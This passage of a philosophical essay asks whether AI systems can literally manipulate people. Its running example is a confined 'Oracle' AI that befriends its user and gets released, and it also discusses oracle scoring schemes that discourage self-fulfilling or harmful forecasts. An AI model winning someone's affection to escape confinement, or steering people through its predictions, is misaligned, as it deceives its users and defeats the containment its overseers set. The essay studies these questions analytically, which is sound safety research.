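Sven Nyholm avoids the pretence by making a weaker claim. In another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, he relies on Baron's earlier description of manipulators as people who deceive others, put pressure on them, or play on their emotions and weaknesses. Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice, and Nyholm suggests that only moral agents, who can act for moral reasons and answer for what they do, can have such a vice. A self-driving car isn't such an agent, even though it can find its own way across a city.

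A machine can nevertheless do some of the things that manipulators do. Nyholm compares this with a social robot that shows the facial expressions and behaviour of affection, which is emotion-like even if the robot feels nothing. A machine's influence on people can be manipulation-like in the same way. The term fits the befriending case well, because the Oracle plays on the user's emotions and may be unable to take responsibility for anything it does.

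But a two-year-old can't answer for what she does either, and parents who say that she manipulates them seem to mean it literally. Nyholm could say that she performs manipulative acts without having the vice, as someone can tell a lie without being a dishonest person. But then a machine might do the same, and Nyholm's argument would not rule out literal manipulation by machines.

Nyholm also thinks that people and machines can manipulate as a team. A military robot may operate alone for a while, but it serves the goals of the people who designed it, monitor it and decide whether to keep using it. Netflix's recommendations and the software Uber uses to nudge its drivers could also be part of such a team. Even the Instagram algorithm could be, since the company wants clicks and the algorithm gets them. The Oracle isn't, because none of the people who built it wants to let it out.

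### Doing without the word

The most drastic option is to stop calling machines manipulative. Pepp and colleagues mention the possibility that such talk belongs to a "bad folk theory of morality". They are inclined to reject this but don't claim to have ruled it out. Dropping the word would be easier if there were another way to say what is wrong with the machines' influence.

Graff gives the example of Alice, a social media user who scrolls past photographs of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her quiet evenings. She then sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. The site's algorithm has learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing photographs like these. Graff compares this with a version in which her friend Brandon happens to invite her at the same moment. Her state of mind is no better when she accepts, but Brandon didn't know about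 it, so he isn't manipulating her. Standard accounts of manipulation give the right answer about Brandon but don't fit the website, because nobody can identify whose intention was at work.

Graff therefore describes the wrong as a risk to Alice's ability to act for her own reasons. To do that, she has to be able to act on considerations that really count in favour of what she does, and her choices have to fit her wider projects. Suppose she has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Going to one concert instead hardly matters, but if the site keeps drawing her toward whatever tempts her at the moment, an important part of her life stops being her own work. Graff adds that the site can wrong her without anyone proving that it distorted a particular choice, just as exposing people to asbestos wrongs them whether or not they develop cancer.

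The befriending case fits this description without any mention of manipulation. Fondness is not a reason to release a dangerous machine, and a user who took the job to keep people safe also acts against a project of their own by releasing it. But many things put people's autonomy at risk, including free drinks in a casino and a badly designed tax form. Graff argues that social media are worse than ordinary life because their algorithms target individual weaknesses. That targeting is a large part of what people meant when they called the algorithms manipulative. Graff is neutral about the word and can accept this, but it suggests that the word referred to something real.

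Others would rather revise the concept of manipulation than abandon it. In *When Does Influence Become Manipulation?*, Yoldaş argues that AI-driven propaganda poses a problem for accounts based on intention, because it may involve no identifiable agent. Yoldaş proposes defining manipulation as "intentional but careless influence". This definition still requires intention, so it isn't clear how it would apply to an Oracle that has none.

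### Whether moral questions have to wait for a definition

Anne Barnhill, whose 2014 definition is the model for influence-centred accounts, later doubted that applying definitions is the best use of philosophers' time. In her chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, she applies several definitions to Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which told undecided voters about his positions on the issues they cared about most. Suppose everything the campaign said was true. On one account this isn't manipulation, because it improves voters' understanding. On others, the answer depends on how broadly informed a voter ought to be, and people disagree about that.

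Barnhill doesn't expect philosophers to agree on a definition, and she worries about what would happen if they did. If they defined manipulation as hidden influence, an advertisement that openly stirred up racist fears would not count, and they might stop examining it, which she calls "a kind of practical ethics malpractice". She recommends finding out which feature of an influence made people call it manipulative, then asking whether that feature is objectionable in the circumstances and whether preventing it would be justified. With the Oracle, the feature is probably that it wins people's affection to affect a decision that affection shouldn't settle. This is objectionable in a machine whose job is to inform people, and its makers have good reason to prevent it.

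Sophie Gibert (2023) goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference, not simply because it is manipulation. Parmer (2024) reports several of her examples in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. In one, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits first to make the sweaters seem cheap by comparison. In another, a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, hoping to provoke a rash move. Both manipulators make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither wrongs anyone.

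Gibert said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that what matters is what kind of actor is interfering and whether it is legitimate for that actor to do so. An obstetrician may explain the risks of abortion to her patient, but may not accost a pregnant woman in the street with the same information. Similarly, one could plausibly complain that consulting the Oracle for information gave it no licence to work on the user's feelings about its release. But Gibert would have to identify the right that the Oracle infringes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this challenge is general, because she must find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation and have independent grounds for believing that it exists.

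Parmer presses this point with a case that Gibert discusses. Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that he has no chance with Sue. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that it is ad hoc to allow a right against being misled while denying one against being manipulated. Gibert's view also implies that people who complain of manipulation are constantly mistaken about what has wronged them, and Parmer thinks Gibert owes an explanation of why.

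Even if Barnhill and Gibert are both right, the Oracle might still manipulate its user. But their arguments make it easier to accept that it doesn't. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intention can still say that the Oracle does serious harm, that its makers must prevent that harm, and that nothing important depends on whether we call it manipulation.

### The same letters from a person and from a machine

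Suppose two guards receive identical letters, one from a human prisoner and the other from an Oracle with no intentions. Each guard grows fond of the writer and opens the door. On the loose-talk view, only the prisoner has manipulated anyone. It may seem arbitrary to treat the letters differently when their words and effects are the same.

Many words for actions work this way, though. Someone who takes an umbrella by mistake leaves its owner as wet as a thief would, but the difference matters because the owner can blame the thief and demand an apology. Similarly, the first guard can ask the prisoner how he could do such a thing, and the prisoner may be ashamed. There may be no point in asking the Oracle. The defender therefore has a reason for the distinction other than prejudice in favour of people.

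The comparison has another weakness. The umbrella's owner will stop calling it theft after learning that someone took the umbrella by mistake, but the second guard might still call it manipulation after learning that training had kept whatever phrases made guards open doors. Some people in the guard's position would decide that nobody had manipulated them after all, while others would say that they now understood how the machine had manipulated them.

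Pepp and colleagues see it as an advantage of their approach that it avoids the "fancy footwork" needed to explain such reactions away. Simplicity is a good reason to choose between theories that do equally well otherwise, but it doesn't show that the reactions are correct. Explaining a reaction away can also be simple, as when we deny that washing machines play pranks. Their own approach requires some explaining away too. They need the explanatory condition to exclude the cases of mud and strangers, and they have to say why so many philosophers have thought that manipulators must have a motive.

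The complaint becomes an argument if defenders keep changing their explanation to suit the case. The explanation that people are really blaming the makers fits the fraudster's chatbot but not Instagram. Projection can explain why people who picture a mind in the algorithm call it manipulative, but not why people who know how it works do so too. Parmer makes a similar objection to Gibert, who seems to choose which right has been infringed after seeing the example. Defenders can fairly answer that they need more than one explanation because people speak loosely for different reasons.

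Challenging people who say the Oracle manipulated its user would help show whether they mean it literally. A man who says a gull stole his sandwich will switch to "took" when told that gulls can't commit theft. But the Oracle's user has no equally plain alternative to "manipulated", so people who keep using the word may mean it literally or may just lack a better one.

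## The view that we should choose the concept that serves us best

People who learn how the Oracle's training worked may still disagree about whether it manipulates anyone, so current usage of "manipulate" may not settle the question. One could instead ask what the word ought to mean. Pepp and colleagues tentatively favour this approach in "Manipulative machines".

### Haslanger's method

The philosopher Sally Haslanger set out the approach in a 2000 paper on gender and race. She pointed out that someone who asks what race is may want to know what people have in mind when they use the word, or what the word actually picks out, which can be different. Or they may want to know why a concept of race is worth having, and which concept would best serve that purpose. Haslanger later called this last project ameliorative, because it tries to improve a concept rather than describe it.

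Her best-known example is "woman". Haslanger wanted a concept that would help people fight sexism, so she defined women, roughly, as people who have a subordinate position in society because others take them to be female. A queen whom nobody subordinates isn't a woman by this definition. Haslanger could accept that because she wasn't trying to match ordinary usage. But Katharine Jenkins objected in 2016 that the definition also leaves out trans women whom others don't perceive as female, and that a concept for fighting injustice ought to include them. So an ameliorative definition can be mistaken. Critics can reject its purpose, or accept the purpose and argue that another definition would serve it better.

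### The case for leaving intention out

Pepp and colleagues' argument about manipulation runs roughly as follows:

1. A concept of manipulation should help people find and limit systematic sources of bad influence.
2. Chance influences are too varied to be worth tracking.
3. Machines are easier to regulate than people's motives.
4. The concept that serves best therefore includes the explanatory condition and doesn't require an intention.

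The first premise gives the concept its purpose. In the Cardiff University article, Pepp and colleagues write that algorithms threaten people's autonomy and well-being. They want to know where to place responsibility and how to prevent at least some of the harm. The second premise deals with the mud and the stranger who looks like Daniel's former partner. A city could do nothing useful with a list of faces that remind people of someone. The explanatory condition excludes such cases and keeps the influences that occur partly because they work. The third premise is why the concept doesn't also require an intention. A regulator can order a company to retrain an algorithm, whereas people's motives can't be improved by order.

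The chapter presents this proposal alongside two others. One slightly changes existing influence-centred accounts. On the other, it doesn't matter whether machines literally manipulate, as long as it is useful to describe them that way. In the Cardiff University article, Pepp and colleagues also suggest that people who call algorithms manipulative may already be making "a straightforward observation" about what algorithms do to their decisions. If so, the concept needs no reform, and the ameliorative argument is mainly for readers who think the present concept requires an intention and are willing to change it.

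### One word with several jobs

People use the concept of manipulation to identify bad influences and to decide whom to trust, whom to blame, and which agreements are valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes a patient's consent invalid.

Cases of consent provide some support for Pepp and colleagues. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation partly because the surgeon's voice reminds her of her late father. Her consent is surely valid, since such chance influences affect every decision. Now suppose a hospital's software has tried out a hundred consent forms and kept the one that most patients sign without reading. Nobody at the hospital intended this, but we could reasonably doubt whether those signatures count as valid consent. Unlike an intention requirement, the explanatory condition correctly distinguishes the two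 cases.

Blame is different, because it usually depends heavily on whether someone meant to do what they did. If one concept can't serve both prevention and blame equally well, the first premise has to include a reason for putting prevention first. Pepp and colleagues have a reasonable one, since algorithms now influence enormous numbers of people. But that is a judgement about priorities, and someone who mostly uses the word about relatives and coworkers could reasonably disagree.

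The first premise also presupposes some way to tell bad influence from good, such as the standard that Tarsney proposes.

### Accidents on a large scale

The second premise is true of faces and mud, but some chance influences are large and regular enough to be worth tracking. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, opens his book *Manipulation* (2025) with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts themselves, and the same was true of negative posts. A software error that hid cheerful posts would presumably have had the same effect. It would be a systematic source of bad influence, and regulators would want to know about it. But it would fail the explanatory condition, because its effect on people's moods would not explain why it was there.

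Pepp and colleagues could reply that people already have words for this, such as "fault" and "defect", and that a fault has a different remedy. A fault is gone once engineers correct the error. But if they delete the Oracle's warm phrases and train it in the same way as before, the training may well produce flattery or pity instead. An influence that exists because it works tends to come back in another form until someone changes what the process rewards.

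This seems to me the best practical reason for a separate concept.

It also explains why the concept should cover both people and machines. If the police stop a con artist from using one trick, he will try another. The training process likewise replaces a blocked trick with a new one, so anyone who wants to limit either has to expect substitutes.

### Whether motives are harder to judge than machines

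Courts judge people's intentions every day. To convict someone of fraud, a court normally has to find that the person was dishonest, and it can infer this from letters, falsified accounts or a story that changed when the police arrived. These inferences are sometimes wrong, but nobody proposes to drop dishonesty from the definition of fraud for that reason.

Machines can be harder to judge than people in this respect. A fraudster may have sent an accomplice a message explaining the plan, but there is usually no record of why a phrase survived an AI's training. Graff similarly objects that nobody can explain many of the outputs of complex learning systems. If investigators can't find out why the Oracle writes warmly, a concept of manipulation that depends on the reason is no easier to apply than one that depends on a motive.

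The best reply is that investigators can experiment on a machine in ways that no court can experiment on a defendant. They can run the same system ten thousand times, changing one detail of the question each time, or train a second copy with a different reward and compare the two. This advantage depends on access to the system, which companies may not want to give, and the experiments can still leave several explanations open.

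A regulator might also avoid the problem by requiring companies to test their systems for harmful influence before release, as Pepp and colleagues recommend. But then the regulator may not need the explanatory condition either. If a test shows that a chatbot makes people reckless with money, the company should fix it whether or not the recklessness explains the chatbot's behaviour. The argument for ignoring intentions can become an argument for looking only at effects. Pepp and colleagues can answer that the explanation still matters for choosing a remedy, since deleting a few phrases fixes an accidental effect but not a behaviour that training will reproduce. This is a good answer, but it makes the explanation more useful to engineers than to whoever decides whether something has gone wrong.

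### Losing someone to be angry with

Sunstein tells two stories that help explain what people might lose by dropping intention. During the Second World War, the philosopher John Rawls heard an army pastor preach that God was aiming the Americans' bullets at the Japanese and protecting the Americans from Japanese bullets. Rawls was furious because he assumed that the pastor knew this was false. Sunstein's own father ran a small construction company near a mental hospital, and a man who lived there often came by and gave him a large cheque, believing that he had the money to cover it. What the man said was also false, but nobody would have been angry with him in the same way.

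If "lying" covered both men, people who heard someone called a liar would no longer know whether to be angry. The same could happen to "manipulation." At present, a woman who says her brother manipulated her has made a complete accusation. If the word also covered habits he had picked up without any motive, people would have to ask what she meant.

One solution is to add a word and distinguish deliberate manipulation from manipulation in general. "Homicide" covers murder, manslaughter and some killings that are nobody's fault, without making murder seem less serious. This distinction would work well in law, where similar ones are routine. It would be clumsier in a quarrel between siblings, but people would probably get used to it.

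However, the broad concept can apply even when nobody has done wrong. Pepp and colleagues want to identify the algorithm as the manipulator and then ask whether the company was careful enough. If it was, the user has been manipulated and has nobody to resent. That may be true of such cases, and if so, it is no objection to the concept. But "the machine manipulated me" would then be a different kind of complaint from "my brother manipulated me".

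### Changing the subject

Someone who asks whether an Oracle could manipulate people may be dissatisfied with the answer that it could if everyone agreed to use "manipulate" in a certain way. The philosopher P. F. Strawson made a similar complaint in 1963 about Rudolf Carnap, who favored replacing everyday concepts with more exact ones. Strawson compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

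Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on why the person asked. Pepp and colleagues' concept is useful to a supervisor deciding whether to leave new guards alone with the Oracle, because it implies that removing a few phrases won't make the machine safe. But the concept doesn't give a useful answer to a guard who has already released the Oracle and wants to know whether it betrayed her.

It also depends on whether the word already had a settled meaning. In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Earlier usage was unsettled, since it counted Pluto as a planet but not several similar objects, and few people would say that astronomers have stopped talking about planets. If usage of "manipulation" is just as unsettled for machines, either answer changes it a little. Defenders of the intention requirement will reply that usage is settled, and that the cases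 of the newly sober Daniel and the hired lookalike show a clear rule, but the explanatory condition implies the same verdicts on both cases.

Sunstein takes a position between describing the concept and choosing it. He compares defining manipulation to legal interpretation as the philosopher Ronald Dworkin understood it, in which a judge must find a principle that fits most earlier decisions and shows them in their best light. Similarly, a definition of manipulation would have to fit most of what people say about manipulation, and if several definitions did, we should choose the most worthwhile one. By this standard, Pepp and colleagues' proposal does fairly well, and would do badly only if it required people to give up many judgements they are sure of.

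### Cohen's alternative to a definition

The charge of changing the subject is weaker still if manipulation never had an exact definition, as Shlomo Cohen argues. In the first chapter of his 2025 book, *An Elusive Concept*, he gives counterexamples to each of the leading definitions.

In one of Cohen's examples, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He tells her, truthfully, that there will be people there who would be excellent for her to meet, but his real motive is that he wants her friend to come with her. Cohen thinks David doesn't manipulate Dina, because she asked and he gave her a good reason. In a second version, David knows that Dina is attracted to him, and he approaches her with the same advice before she asks for any. Cohen thinks this is manipulation. He is testing Moti Gorin's definition of manipulation, which doesn't mention who started the conversation. People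 must already understand manipulation to see that this matters, so their understanding can't come from the definition.

The third chapter, *Manipulation* (Cohen 2025), offers a "cluster concept" instead, with ten criteria. None is necessary, but a case that meets more of them is closer to a standard example. Two concern the influencer's intention, namely what kind it is and how intense it is. The others are:

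- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake
- making the target a pawn in the influencer's grand plan
- how little people would expect such influence in the situation

If the Oracle in the befriending case has no mind, it seems to meet six of the ten criteria. Its warmth influences the user's thinking, appeals to a need for company, and leads to a decision that the user hasn't properly thought through. The user doesn't know why the machine is so friendly and may suffer badly from releasing it. Although the user started the conversation, as Dina did, they asked for information about bridges or vaccines, not for affection. The remaining four criteria are difficult to meet without a mind. They include the two about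 intention, and it is doubtful that a mindless machine can act for its own sake or have a grand plan that uses anyone as a pawn. The Oracle would therefore be a recognisable case of manipulation but not a close match for a standard one, and it would be a closer match if it turned out to have aims.

According to *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen 2025), people recognise manipulation by seeing one party as operating another like a machine. An influence can change gradually until people begin to see it this way. This helps to explain why people disagree about the Oracle. Those who see it as having learned to operate the guard will call its influence manipulation, while those who look for somebody doing the operating may not.

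Relying on what people see is a problem here because the charmed user sees only a friend, while other people imagine a mind in every chatbot and may see manipulation too easily. Cohen can reply that the best judges are people who know how the influence came about. He still expects some disagreement, and doesn't expect everyone to accept every example in a book on manipulation. Such disagreement is less of a problem for philosophers than for a regulator, who has to draw a line when deciding whether to fine a company.

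Pepp and colleagues' method can help to draw the line. If manipulation is a matter of resemblance, a regulator can decide how much resemblance is enough for a given purpose, and which criteria to emphasise, without claiming that the others don't matter. But this doesn't obviously favour dropping intention as a criterion. A regulator could keep it as a factor that makes a case clearer and a penalty heavier, roughly as Cohen does.

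Cohen would also question the premise that the concept exists to find bad influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he thinks manipulation isn't even typically bad, and that he counts as manipulation many small kindnesses that make social life easier, such as calming a nervous person by means other than reasons. On this view, a host who praises a shy guest's terrible joke is manipulating her and is right to do so. If Cohen is right about the everyday concept, Pepp and colleagues' proposal changes it more than it first appears to.

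### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has already had to decide whether a ban on manipulation by AI should depend on intention. *Article 5* of its AI Act, in paragraph 1(a), forbids companies and others to market, put into service or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
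2. It does so "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" how people behave, because it noticeably reduces their capacity to decide in an informed way.
3. This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to be.

The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the ban applies only if all the conditions are met. It adds that the ban aims to stop AI from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends", which is close to Cohen's metaphor.

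The words "or the effect" extend the final wording to AI systems that learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it, if those systems also meet the other conditions. An earlier draft, which Boucher quotes on a blog, covered only subliminal techniques that a system deployed "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour", so a company could have defended itself by showing that it had no such purpose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* explains that AI systems can learn manipulative behaviour that their designers never intended. One way this can happen is through training on human data.

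The European Commission's *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, explains the ban. The ban can apply even if the provider (the company that supplies a system) or the deployer (whoever uses it professionally) didn't intend to cause significant harm. But if the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the provider or deployer couldn't control or reasonably foresee, it may not be possible to assume that they intended to distort anyone's behaviour. This exception partly overlaps with the explanatory condition, since it would excuse a company for a coincidence like Daniel's. But the exception depends on what the company could foresee, whereas the explanatory condition depends on why the system behaved as it did. The recital also covers people who are aware of a technique and still can't resist it, so manipulation doesn't have to be hidden to fall under the law.

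The word "purposefully" is harder to reconcile with a ban that doesn't depend on purpose. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions do not require human intent to deceive, and it is enough that the system deploys manipulative techniques. Another firm, Freshfields, reports that techniques count as purposefully manipulative if they are designed to influence or control people's behaviour or "objectively aim" to do so, and that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. This comes close to Pepp and colleagues' concept, since an influence can objectively aim at an effect without anyone having it in mind, and "incidental" fits an influence whose effect doesn't explain why it is there.

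Lawyers don't all read the guidelines this way. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads them as requiring the provider or deployer to intend significant harm, but Recital 29 explicitly says that this intent is not required. The guidelines are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

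A 2026 amendment kept Article 5's ban on manipulation and added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that they cover AI systems that create or manipulate intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that create or manipulate child sexual abuse material. "Manipulate" here means altering a picture, which is closer to the word's original sense of handling things. Cohen notes that its first recorded use in English for controlling people psychologically dates only from 1828.

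Suppose that a company sells access to an Oracle, and the Oracle befriends a customer who then releases it. The company didn't want this, but the Act covers effects as well as objectives. The Oracle's warmth came from the company's own training, not from some outside factor, and a company that confined the machine can hardly call the danger unforeseeable. If the escape is likely to cause significant harm, the company has probably broken the law. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative techniques, whose provider should build in safeguards before putting it on the market. Pepp and colleagues ask for a similar precaution.

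The Act is therefore evidence that lawmakers can write a ban that doesn't depend on anyone's intention to cause harm. It is weaker evidence about the concept of manipulation, because laws often hold people responsible for harm they didn't intend. A grocer may have to pay for selling spoiled fish, but we wouldn't call him a poisoner. A defender of the intention requirement could support the Act and say that some of the harmful products it bans manipulate people only in a loose sense. The Act doesn't contradict this, since it doesn't define "manipulative".

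The penalties also make it harder to say which concept serves best, because the most useful one for a court may not be the most useful one for everybody else. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly for this reason, the guidelines recommend interpreting the prohibitions narrowly. Someone warning friends about an app doesn't have this reason for caution, and a broad concept that includes doubtful cases would serve them better.

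### Sunstein's right against manipulation

Sunstein accepts that the law may need its own concept of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but he proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. He thinks an approximate definition is enough for that right, as long as it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate. He applies the right to artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and "sludge" (making an action needlessly difficult to discourage people from taking it), among other things.

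Sunstein's book offers two quite different accounts of manipulation and allows that there are others. Cohen quotes an earlier working definition, under which an effort to influence people's choices is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" their capacity for reflection and deliberation. The befriending case fits most of this definition, since warmth gives the user nothing to deliberate about, but an "effort" normally requires someone who is trying. In one of Sunstein's examples, a platform's AI learns which videos each user is likely to click on, until some users, including many teenagers, seem to become addicted. The company in that example is trying to keep people watching, but the Oracle's makers weren't trying to get anyone to release it. The definition would therefore cover the Oracle only if a training process can also make an effort.

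Like Pepp and colleagues, Sunstein shapes his definition to suit a practical purpose. But he proposes it for the law and doesn't redefine the everyday word, so nobody can accuse him of changing the subject. For the same reason, his definition doesn't settle whether the Oracle really manipulated its user.

A right has one advantage over a concept meant mainly for prevention, because it belongs to the person whose judgement suffered. If the law let people enforce such a right without proving intent, the user could demand an apology or compensation as someone the company had wronged, not just as the buyer of a faulty product. That would restore some of what is lost when "manipulation" no longer implies intent, but only against the company, so a user who felt betrayed by the Oracle itself would still have no one to be angry with.

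## Whether the Oracle's answers are chosen for their effect on people

In the befriending case, the Oracle writes warmly because warmth wins the user over. The example stipulates this, but with a real machine someone would have to find out two things that are easy to confuse: whether the Oracle gives an answer because of how it will affect the reader, and whether the Oracle intends that effect.

Pepp and colleagues' condition is only about what explains the Oracle's answer, whereas Baron requires the Oracle to have an aim.

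### Oracles that pursue goals and Oracles that predict

Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume a worst case in which the Oracle gives whichever output brings it the most reward, escaping brings the maximum, and at least one possible output would eventually lead to its release. The Oracle therefore gives that output whatever the question was, and chooses it only for its effect on the reader.

An Oracle that only makes predictions seems very different. If someone asks it who will win an election, it names the most likely winner. Its designers gave it no goal except accuracy, so one might expect it to describe the world without influencing it.

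Rubi and Johannes explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that if engineers reward an Oracle for accuracy, it can do well either by working out what will happen or by giving answers that make events easier to predict. They call an Oracle "consequence-aware" if it takes the effects of its predictions into account when choosing them, and "consequence-blind" if it doesn't.

Engineers may not be able to tell which kind of Oracle they have built. Suppose they train one on old share prices. Its predictions can't have affected those prices, so both kinds would give the same answers. They would differ only once people began to act on the predictions. Rubi and Johannes think a consequence-blind Oracle would be ideal for safety, but they doubt that training will produce one by default, and they don't know how to make that more likely.

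### A forecast that changes what it predicts

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's forecasting example, a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody read a forecast of it. Once people read one, the profit becomes 4.2 (70% of 6) plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 therefore leads to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. Publishing 7.8 instead doesn't help, because the profit then rises to 8.88.

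Only one forecast comes true when people read it. If we call it *f*, then *f* = 4.2 + 0.6*f*, which gives *f* = 10.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't calculate this figure, but it follows from theirs.

Whether the Oracle says 6 or 10.5 depends on how its makers score it. Suppose the penalty for an error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the actual profit:

| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Penalty if people read it | Penalty if nobody reads it |
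|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.17 | 3.24 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 20.25 |
| 15 | 13.2 | 3.24 | 81 |

The Oracle gets its best score by forecasting 10.5 if its makers score the forecasts that people read, and by forecasting 6 if they score only forecasts that nobody reads.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found a way to get useful answers from an Oracle that is scored only on forecasts nobody reads. Each time someone asks a question, the system has a small chance of hiding the answer from everyone. If the answer is hidden, an automatic process waits for the real result and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the Oracle shuts down without any reward, and people then read its answer. Because only hidden answers can earn a reward, the Oracle does best by answering every question as if nobody will read the answer. In a simulation with 26 fictional companies, a small neural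 network trained this way eventually made no errors in its hidden forecasts. Its published forecasts stayed wrong because they described what would have happened if nobody had read them.

Squared error is a sensible penalty because a forecaster who can't affect the outcome does best, on average, by reporting the value they expect. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention another rule with the same property, which adds the square of the actual profit to the squared-error score. The two rules are interchangeable for hidden forecasts, since the Oracle can't influence the profit. But if the makers used the second rule for published forecasts, the Oracle would gain by pushing the profit up. With the figures above, a forecast of 100 would produce a profit of only 64.2 and still score far better than the accurate forecast of 10.5. The Oracle would exaggerate as much as it could, even though the rule is a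 standard one for rewarding accuracy.

### What the accounts imply about 6 and 10.5

An Oracle that answers 6 because of the hidden-forecast scoring misleads its readers, since the company will earn 7.8. But it would answer 6 however they reacted. Their reaction doesn't explain the answer, so the explanatory condition excludes this forecast, as it does the mud. The intention view and Klenk's account also exclude it, because the forecast has neither the aim nor the function of influencing anyone. Only an influence-centred account without the explanatory condition might count it as manipulation, for example if an investor believed the forecast and sold too early.

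The Oracle that says 10.5 takes its readers into account, and would say 6 if they ignored forecasts. But its forecast is accurate, and believing an accurate forecast does not harm judgement in the way the explanatory condition requires.

The verdict could depend on why the profit rises. If suppliers offer the company better terms because they rightly expect it to do well, their judgement is sound. If shoppers buy its coats just because it is in the news, part of the profit comes from people acting for poor reasons, which is part of why the Oracle answers 10.5.

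This Oracle optimises for accuracy, so its forecast doesn't have the function of getting people to buy coats. It therefore probably doesn't manipulate anyone on Klenk's account either.

On the intention view, it matters whether the Oracle is trying to influence people or only accounting for the influence its answer will have. A pollster who knows that publishing a poll brings out extra voters might adjust her figure to match the result she expects after publication. She accounts for her influence without trying to have any. The Oracle that says 10.5 may be doing the same, since no other forecast would have come true.

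This defence doesn't work when several forecasts would come true. Rubi and Johannes describe a highly trusted Oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so prices move as predicted either way. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine which forecast it should give, and an Oracle aware of its forecasts' consequences might choose whichever outcome is easier to predict.

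Suppose someone asks such an Oracle whether a shaky bank will survive the week. If it gives the bank a 90% chance, most depositors stay calm and the chance really is 90%. If it says the bank will certainly fail, they all withdraw their money and the bank certainly fails. Under the squared penalty, the first forecast receives an average penalty of 0.09 and the second receives no penalty. An Oracle scored on published forecasts therefore does best by giving the perfectly accurate forecast that ruins the bank.

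If the pollster had picked the result that was easiest to forecast, she could not say that she was only allowing for her influence. The Oracle also chose its answer without regard for whether the depositors already had any reason to withdraw their money, so Klenk would probably count the choice as manipulation. Barnhill's definition is harder to apply, because each depositor has a true belief and, once the others are withdrawing their money, a good reason to do the same.

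Scoring only hidden forecasts removes the Oracle's incentive to ruin the bank, but it may not be enough if there is more than one Oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have an Oracle that answers as if nobody will read its own forecast, but accounts for people reading the other's. If both Oracles forecast the company's profit, and people react to either forecast in the way described above, each must forecast 4.2 plus 60% of the other's forecast, which is only possible if both forecast 10.5. Neither Oracle gains anything by influencing people, yet both give the same forecast as an Oracle scored on a forecast that people read.

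### A test for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a testable definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

Suppose Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them, so she intends them to grow. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still start the fire if something else were going to destroy the car, but he wouldn't if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

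People often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, but she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would make another action just as good. This set includes all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

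Whether an effect counts as intended under this definition also depends on the circumstances. Suppose a recommendation algorithm shows someone addictive videos because they keep him watching. It intends him to watch. But if he falls asleep with the app running, it doesn't intend the "watching" that follows, because that would have happened whatever it showed him.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, because it is hard to see how a machine represents its options internally. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the machine changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that makes the best choice however its surroundings change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

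They tried the behavioural test on GPT-4. When a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to get emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, it had intended to get him medical attention. They also told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

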